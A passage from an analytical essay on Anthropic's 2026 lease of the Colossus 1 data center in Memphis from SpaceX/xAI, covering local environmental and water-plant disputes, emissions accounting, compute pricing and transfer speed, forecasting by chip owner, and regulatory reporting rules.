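Steve Cohen, the city's congressman, had asked in April for "rock-solid, airtight assurances", according to Construction Owners' *Congressman Cohen Urges Resumption of Colossus Water Recycling Plant Construction in Memphis*. The city had few ways to get them. The mayor's office said it could not order a private company to build a plant that had received no public incentives. The city's chief legal officer, Tannera George Gibson, told the council that the city could take the land back if SpaceX did not begin substantial construction within a year of the sale,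 which closed in mid-May. But the city had earlier told Wittenberg and Willson that it could buy the land back only if construction had not begun. The company had, by its own count, already spent tens of millions of dollars on work at the site, so SpaceX could argue that it had met the condition before it owned the land.

Council members also disagreed with the administration about who would run the plant. JB Smiley remembered hearing that the company would eventually turn the plant over to the city. Gibson said the plan had always been for xAI to own and operate it.

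In June, Mayor Paul Young announced that Michael Nicolls, the president of SpaceXAI, had committed to resuming construction of the company's wastewater-treatment plant by the first quarter of 2027. *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* (Johnson, 2026) reported that residents wanted the commitment in writing. The company followed with a letter in September, and on 20 November The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume* reported that work would restart in January.

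As of early December, the data center still runs on drinking water. Work on the plant stopped about six months before the original opening date, so even if it restarted now on the same schedule, the plant could not open until mid-2027. It will probably take longer, because McGowen said the original engineers had left and the project needed a new design team. Wastewater Digest's account of the June meeting mentions Young, xAI and MLGW, but not Anthropic.

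### How Memphis received Anthropic

Activists blocked the entrance to Colossus 1 on 1 May to protest its turbines. Five days later, Young welcomed Anthropic as the site's new user. He praised the company for building its technology with "guardrails that the world can learn from", and said its staff had expressed genuine interest in being "a great neighbor in Memphis, not just a tenant", the Memphis Flyer reported. He also expected strong partners to "invest meaningful resources" in the city, but did not mention an amount or a project.

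In its announcement of the deal, Anthropic made no specific promises to Memphis. It mentioned working with local leaders to invest in communities that host its facilities, but in a passage about expanding abroad.

Some local writers were unimpressed. Joseph Ryan Kelly, a former public school teacher, wrote in *On xAI, Mayor Young is gaslighting Memphis* that if the mayor really saw the partnership as unequivocally good news, he was "badly misreading the moment". The 512 Pixels blogger called the deal "both infuriating and hilarious", and expected it to help Claude's customers and SpaceX's finances but change little else. He thought the one useful thing Anthropic could do for the local environment was to restart the water plant project.

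### Should Anthropic have rented this site?

Willison, the software developer, objected the day after the announcement. He pointed out that the site's turbines had at first run without permits or pollution controls, and called signing up with "this particular data center" a "really bad look" when data centers were already a heated political issue. He also mentioned reports linking the site to more hospital admissions. That point is weaker, because the asthma figures that opponents usually cite describe the area before the turbines could have affected it.

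Willison quoted Andy Masley as saying, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". Masley has written at length against claims about data centers that he considers misleading, including the claim that AI uses too much water. His verdict is more damaging than the same words from a campaigner would be, because he usually disputes criticism of data centers.

Critics can object to the lease even if Anthropic added no pollution, because its rent rewards xAI for running turbines before it had a permit, which gained xAI months on its competitors. When the companies signed, SpaceX was running more turbines without air permits in Southaven to power Colossus 2. Climate Insiders, a newsletter, argued that Anthropic was "propping up the same playbook" and reported that one company, Enduring Planet, had publicly canceled Anthropic over the deal. Anthropic could also have asked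 for something in return. If Colossus 1 accounts for about $850 million of the monthly fee, about a week's rent would pay for the $200 million water plant.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that the chips would have run anyway. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers, and Google rented some of its capacity within weeks. If Anthropic had refused, another developer would probably have used the building, and Anthropic would have needed chips elsewhere, possibly at a new site with new gas turbines. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, saw the need for electricity and chips as the reason a developer known for its emphasis on safety had turned to Musk. Colossus 1 was also cleaner by then than its reputation suggested. It had a much larger grid connection and 15 permitted turbines with pollution controls, and Climate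 Insiders noted that most online criticism confused it with Colossus 2.

This is a good answer to the charge that renting the building created its pollution, but it depends on the site being used just as heavily without Anthropic. xAI was getting little useful work out of its computers, while Anthropic was short of chips and had a strong reason to keep them busy, so electricity and water use may well have risen after the handover. The rent also helps SpaceX pay for new data centers.

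Others say the harm itself is exaggerated. Young complained in 2025 of claims made "without being rooted in fact", and the University of Memphis researchers' model predicted only small changes in air quality. Joshi (2026), a fierce critic of the deal, provides some of the best numbers for this side in *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all*, which cites a database of 1,358 existing and planned data center projects. More than 800 have a worse fine-particle footprint than Colossus 1, and more than 600 have a higher health cost. Joshi uses the comparison to argue that the whole industry is bad. Many of those projects may never go ahead, and a national ranking is little comfort to people in Boxtown, who already lived with a refinery and a steelworks.

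The replies do not settle the objection about money. Anthropic may have added little pollution by choosing Colossus 1, but it paid an owner that had put speed ahead of permits and whose main promise to the city was on hold.

### The pledge on electricity prices

Anthropic wrote in its May announcement that it had recently promised to pay for any rise in consumers' electricity prices "caused by our data centers in the US". A data center can raise other customers' bills in two main ways. The utility may build new lines and substations and spread the cost over all its customers, or the extra demand may force it to generate or buy more expensive power.

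The sentence leaves unclear whether "our data centers" includes those that Anthropic only rents. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers sites built for Anthropic, such as those in its $50 billion program with the data center company Fluidstack, and excludes Colossus 1, where SpaceX is the utility's customer. A broader reading would include any site Anthropic uses, which would be more useful to the public because the company gets much of its computing power from other companies' buildings.

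Even on the broad reading, Memphis might receive little. Anthropic would have to cover increases "caused by" the data center, but Colossus 1 had its grid connections before Anthropic arrived. xAI had paid for substation work, although it could recover some of the cost. Anthropic could reasonably say it had caused only the increase in power use since May, and the effect of that increase would be hard to separate from everything else that affects TVA's prices.

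SpaceX also has a commitment, made at a White House meeting in March, when xAI and other AI companies agreed to build their own power generation so that household electricity prices would not rise. The price pledges do not address the drawback of this approach in Memphis, where the company's own generation has mostly meant gas turbines near people's homes.

### Counting the emissions as Anthropic's

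Joshi writes that Anthropic does not publish its energy use or emissions, so outsiders have to estimate them from its contracts. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) does so, assigning emissions to the company that uses the computers, whoever owns them. It identifies data centers where Anthropic has contracted for a total of 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of capacity and estimates how much electricity each will use. It then counts emissions from any on-site gas plant and, for grid power, from the power plants that would probably run more to meet the extra demand.

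The result is 17 to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. About 87% of the electricity would come from gas and 11% from coal. The total depends heavily on which power plants are counted. An estimate based on TVA's average mix would be lower because it would include nuclear and hydroelectric plants. Better Data Center Project reasons that those plants would have run anyway, so a new user mostly causes more fossil fuel to be burned.

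Colossus 1 is a small part of the total. Joshi puts its electricity use at about 2.9 terawatt-hours a year. At the average emissions rate that Better Data Center Project calculates for Anthropic's sites, roughly 1,050 pounds per megawatt-hour, that would produce about 1.4 million metric tons a year, or 4% of the middle estimate. The actual figure depends on how often SpaceX runs the turbines and how heavily Anthropic uses the chips. A 30-megawatt solar plant next to the building would supply less than 2% of its electricity.

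The group also says that Anthropic's 2028 emissions could exceed the 2025 electricity emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. The comparison is uneven because the three companies' figures cover electricity they buy for themselves, while Anthropic's include fuel that its landlords burn on site. Under standard corporate accounting, SpaceX would report the exhaust from its turbines as direct emissions, and Anthropic would report its share as indirect emissions from a supplier. Both counts are legitimate, but adding them together would count the same exhaust twice. In a count by user, the handover moved existing emissions from xAI to Anthropic without necessarily changing the site's total.

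### Taxes and jobs

The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* projected that xAI would add 500 jobs. That forecast covers xAI in the city, so it doesn't show how many people work at Colossus 1. The chamber is also hardly neutral, since ProPublica found that it had a five-member team dedicated to xAI and had sent residents a mailer with inaccurate information. WREG reported that in 2025 Young proposed an ordinance to direct tax revenue from xAI into investments for Memphians.

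The agreement with Anthropic gives little reason to expect taxes or jobs to change, because SpaceX still owns the chips, which make up most of the site's value, and still needs people to run the building. SpaceX's purchase of the property could affect taxes more. It paid $185 million, more than five times what Phoenix Investors had paid, and the county may consider that price when it next values the building.

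## How fast computing capacity changes hands: Colossus 1 compared with other routes

xAI had spent 15 months building and expanding the data center. In May 2026, Anthropic expected to get access to it in less than a month. The table compares that expected wait with other intervals in the site's history.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From the start of work to the announcement of 100,000 GPUs, May to September 2024 | 122 |
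| From that announcement to the agreement with Anthropic, 6 May 2026 | 611 |
| From the agreement to the end of May, when Anthropic expected to have access | 25 |
| Notice that either side must give to end the agreement | 90 |

The 122 days were short because xAI started with a finished building and brought in temporary power. The 611 days measure how long xAI wanted the machines for itself, not how long a transfer takes, and in that time it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI had the newest chips, the Blackwell GPUs, to itself for less time, since 288 days passed between Musk's report of them and the deal.

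Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center for less than ten months, until Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. When Anthropic signed the lease, New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as Colossus 1.

The 25 days is a promised transfer time rather than a measured one, and it excludes the negotiations. It could be this short because the chips were already running and Anthropic already had software for them.

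Ninety days' notice is short for a contract worth billions, and shorter than the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus 1. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic could not build a replacement in time even at xAI's pace, and xAI needed about three more weeks after construction to get all its chips working. Anthropic would have to find another existing site.

### Anthropic's slower suppliers

The table compares Colossus 1 with the other suppliers Anthropic named in May. Anthropic had made the Amazon and Google agreements a month earlier.

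| Supplier | Size of the agreement | Wait for the first large delivery |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Colossus 1) | More than 300 megawatts | Less than a month |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | About eight months for nearly 1 gigawatt |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | At least eight months |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Not stated |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of data centers | Not stated |

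The slower agreements are far larger. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives a smaller figure of about 3.5 gigawatts for the Google chips that Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031. Even that is more than ten times the IT power of Colossus 1.

Amazon can add computing capacity quickly, but not for a customer who needs chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that between late December 2025 and late March 2026 it added about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or four fifths of Colossus 1's capacity, at New Carlisle, a site that Anthropic uses. Amazon had to order those chips and prepare the buildings long before. When Anthropic's demand grew much faster than planned in the first quarter of 2026, it was too late to order more for May.

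Dedicated sites take even longer to start up. Epoch AI's data for Lake Mariner, a Fluidstack site used by Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, begin in October 2024 with no chips. The site had about 72,000 H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, and in June Epoch AI expected it to reach 270,000 by the end of October. At that point, two years after the data begin, it would be about as large as Colossus 1, but Anthropic would share it with G42.

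Colossus 1 therefore gave Anthropic early capacity in addition to the ordinary construction it was already paying for. By November 2026, New Carlisle alone had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, three times as much as the Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

### What speed costs

Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, said that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has published the premium's size, but it can be estimated roughly.

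Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $15 billion a year for chips that need about 540 megawatts, or roughly $28 billion a year per gigawatt. Building a gigawatt costs about $38 billion by Epoch AI's general rule. An owner who wrote that off over four years, borrowed at 8% and paid $70 per megawatt-hour for electricity would spend about $12 billion a year, excluding staff and repairs. By this estimate, Anthropic pays more than twice what the capacity would cost such an owner. The estimate depends heavily on the four-year write-off period. If the chips became worthless after two years, the owner would spend about $21 billion a year, and much of the apparent premium would be a fair charge for the risk of owning them.

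The published figures are too limited for a price comparison with the Amazon agreement, although it looks far cheaper. InterCapital reports that Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Divided by 5 gigawatts, that is only $2 billion a year per gigawatt, too little even to cover the cost of the chips. This calculation divides the minimum spending by the maximum capacity, and it ignores that Amazon will deliver the capacity in stages.

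Anthropic also gave up security of supply. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, so both companies would lose a lot from a sudden break. Long contracts do not remove the risk entirely. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might ["prioritize their own compute needs"], as Forlini reports. Such contracts also leave Anthropic exposed if demand for Claude falls. It has committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, under agreements lasting up to 20 years, and would still owe most of that money, whereas it could leave SpaceX within months. That flexibility is part of what Anthropic pays for.

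### SpaceX's other customers

Google agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Saleem writes that most of them are at Colossus 2. Google designs its own AI chips and is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, so the deal suggests that the shortage of computing capacity had reached even its largest owners. At full rates, the Anthropic and Google contracts were together worth about $26 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

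Reflection, a start-up building open models, is a much smaller customer. It pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for GB300s, newer Blackwell chips, at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Saleem puts the deal at $6.3 billion and says it ends in June 2029, but payments through that month would total only $5.4 billion. Payments through December 2029 would match his total.

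Reflection has not said how many GPUs it gets. At Google's price, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs, perhaps equivalent to 45,000 H100s. That would be nearly twice the 24,000 H100s that Musk said xAI had rented from Oracle before it built Colossus 1. Reflection got "immediate access", Axios reported, without having to build a data center.

Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that SpaceX was also discussing a contract with the Pentagon in July. With such different customers, renting out computers looks more like a business than a way to dispose of one problematic data center, even if the customers can leave on short notice.

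### Transfers that did not involve SpaceX

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their large data center in Abilene, Texas. Negotiations had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), and Meta considered taking the site. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the project three weeks after Bloomberg's report, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026).

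The Abilene expansion changed hands as fast as Colossus 1 did, but Microsoft got no working computers. In January, contractors were still clearing the land. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* forecasts that the first building will open in September 2027, nearly 18 months after Microsoft's announcement. The two completed buildings should have about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, more than five times as many as Colossus 1.

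In a similar move in April, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips from the cloud company Nscale at a campus in Narvik, Norway, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had wanted about half of the 230-megawatt site but never signed a contract, Quartz (2026) reported. The deal was therefore less of a transfer than Bloomberg's headline implies.

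A closer parallel would be a deal that Anthropic discussed with Meta in July. Meta, which competes with Anthropic, would rent it existing computing capacity for about $10 billion over two years. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the option to cancel early, as it can with SpaceX. The talks were at an early stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* noted that Meta was building a cloud business. Meta could have gotten the idea of leasing out capacity from SpaceX, or bought more chips than its own models needed.

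Renting computers from a competitor and taking over an abandoned project are therefore both common. Colossus 1 is different because a leading developer turned over an entire working site, where it had trained its own flagship models, to a direct rival.

### What made this transfer easy

SpaceX owned the chips and ran the site, so it could offer the whole building without asking a cloud company or another tenant to move. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe was constructing the buildings, Oracle was to supply the computing and OpenAI was to use it, so negotiations over an expansion had to satisfy all three companies.

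SpaceX also gave up little by leasing Colossus 1, because xAI had moved its training to Colossus 2 and was making poor use of its chips. An owner whose data center was full of paying customers or its own training jobs would have to displace them first, and would want more money.

The chips were standard Nvidia models that Anthropic already knew how to use. Anthropic also needed chips badly enough to accept a rival as landlord, a high price and a short contract. Much of the industry was short of computing power too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and that the industry was still not buying enough computing power to meet demand. If there were a surplus, an owner could still hand over a working site in a month, but it might not find anyone to take it.

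The first two conditions are the rarest, because a company that has spent billions on a data center usually wants to use it. They could become more common if the largest data centers keep doubling in size every seven months, because developers will then have more sites that are too old or small to train their next model but still good for inference.

### Colossus 1 against the total

Colossus 1, with 340 megawatts, is no longer near the top of Epoch AI's ranking. In November 2026, New Carlisle ranked first with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, Colossus 2 second with 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site third with 824. The gap between the first two is well within the margin of error.

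Colossus 1 is also small compared with chip production. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of Colossus 1 every 13 days, although those chips need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The total in use grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, so a site that stayed the same size lost more than 60% of its share of the world's computing power.

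The site mattered much more to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had significantly fewer. Colossus 1 therefore equaled more than 16% of Anthropic's capacity at that time, and probably much more. It became available to Anthropic in about a month, during which the world's capacity grew by about 8%.

Further jumps of this kind are possible because the leading AI developers probably use less than half of all AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many of their chips serve cloud customers or run advertising and recommendation systems. A developer with enough money could rent more of these chips without waiting for new construction, but it would have to outbid the current users.

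### Forecasts that count by owner

Researchers often track computing power by owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for instance, found that companies had come to own most AI supercomputers and that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. Renting doesn't affect either finding, but it can mislead forecasters who use an owner's total to predict how good the owner's models will be.

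SpaceX is the clearest example of how counting chips by owner can mislead. Its June power figure implied about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites. If the Colossus 2 chips are as fast as B200s, Anthropic's contract covered about 516,000 of these and Google's about 278,000, which left SpaceX with roughly 290,000. A forecaster counting by owner would have credited SpaceX's own AI unit with almost four times the computing power it had kept. Using Saleem's higher count of over 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, the forecaster would still have credited it with nearly twice what it had kept. The same method would leave out Reflection, because it rents all its chips and owns none to count.

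Forecasts can also be roughly right about a data center's capacity but wrong about who will use it. When Epoch AI introduced its data center directory, it predicted that "xAI's Colossus 2" would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In its June update, it expected about 1.1 million by July and listed three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a programming-tool company that SpaceX was buying.

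Listing users solves the problem only if the list has dates. The same update lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row, including those for 2024, when xAI was about to train Grok 3 there. Anyone who used the table to plot Anthropic's growth would credit it with 100,000 H100s that it did not have. A better table would record when each user started and stopped using the site.

Even a dated list would be imprecise for some users. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The difference between the low and high estimates is more than five times the capacity of Colossus 1. For the biggest companies, forecasters may learn more from better information about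 how chips are divided internally than from tracking leases.

Most of Meta's new capacity now comes from other companies' data centers, according to SemiAnalysis. If Meta rented some of that capacity to Anthropic, a careless count could include the same chips three times, once each for their owner, Meta and Anthropic.

Spending is an alternative measure that includes rented machines. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But spending also rises with price. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter total went on expensive short-term capacity, so its computing power probably grew more slowly than its spending.

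Ownership still matters for a longer forecast, because SpaceX can recall its chips. It may matter even more for countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a large share of the world's computing power. The Colossus 1 deal is consistent with that argument, because the building stayed in Tennessee and its owner kept the power to withdraw access. But the deal weakens the idea that a country's own developers will necessarily be the ones using its data centers.

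Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to serve subscribers, so the site's effect on Anthropic's next model depends on how many chips the lease freed elsewhere. Anthropic has not published that number, and the count of chips at Colossus 1 is not enough to predict the effect.

### Rules that follow the building

Governments have tried to use data centers to find powerful AI developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters that they acquired, developed or possessed. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. The first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 had almost twice that capacity, and the full site has more than five times as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

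Under that wording, xAI would clearly have had to report the site in 2024. Anthropic's duty in 2026 would have been less clear, because it neither built nor owns the cluster. A regulator with only the owner's report would have known where the chips were, but within a month could have been wrong about which developer was using them.

Rules can avoid this by counting the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, no matter who owned the chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 50 times as many. But a training threshold is a poor measure of how widely a developer can deploy a finished model, and the Memphis lease gave Anthropic more capacity for deployment.

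Another approach is to make cloud providers identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. That proposal would not have covered Anthropic, which is American. A broader version could require any provider to tell the government when one customer takes more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a rule would fit Colossus 1 well, because SpaceX already knows who its tenant is.

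Such a duty would work less well for a developer that spreads its jobs across suppliers. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, and each supplier sees only its own part. The government would have to add up their reports, and a customer that wanted to stay hidden could rent through subsidiaries. An annual report could miss a customer that came and went under a 90-day clause, and even a quarterly report could arrive after the chips had changed hands again.

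A provider also knows who is renting but may not know what the customer runs. Finding out would require monitoring, which is a serious objection when the provider and customer compete. Forlini reports that Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. A legal duty to inspect workloads would give those suppliers a reason to look more closely. Reporting only the customer's name, the amount of capacity and the dates would reveal less but would be enough to correct a table of owners.

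Both companies announced this deal themselves, but investors and the public learned the price, the notice period and the inclusion of Colossus 2 from prospectuses, which the companies had to publish because they were selling shares. Two private companies could have made the same agreement without disclosing any of this.
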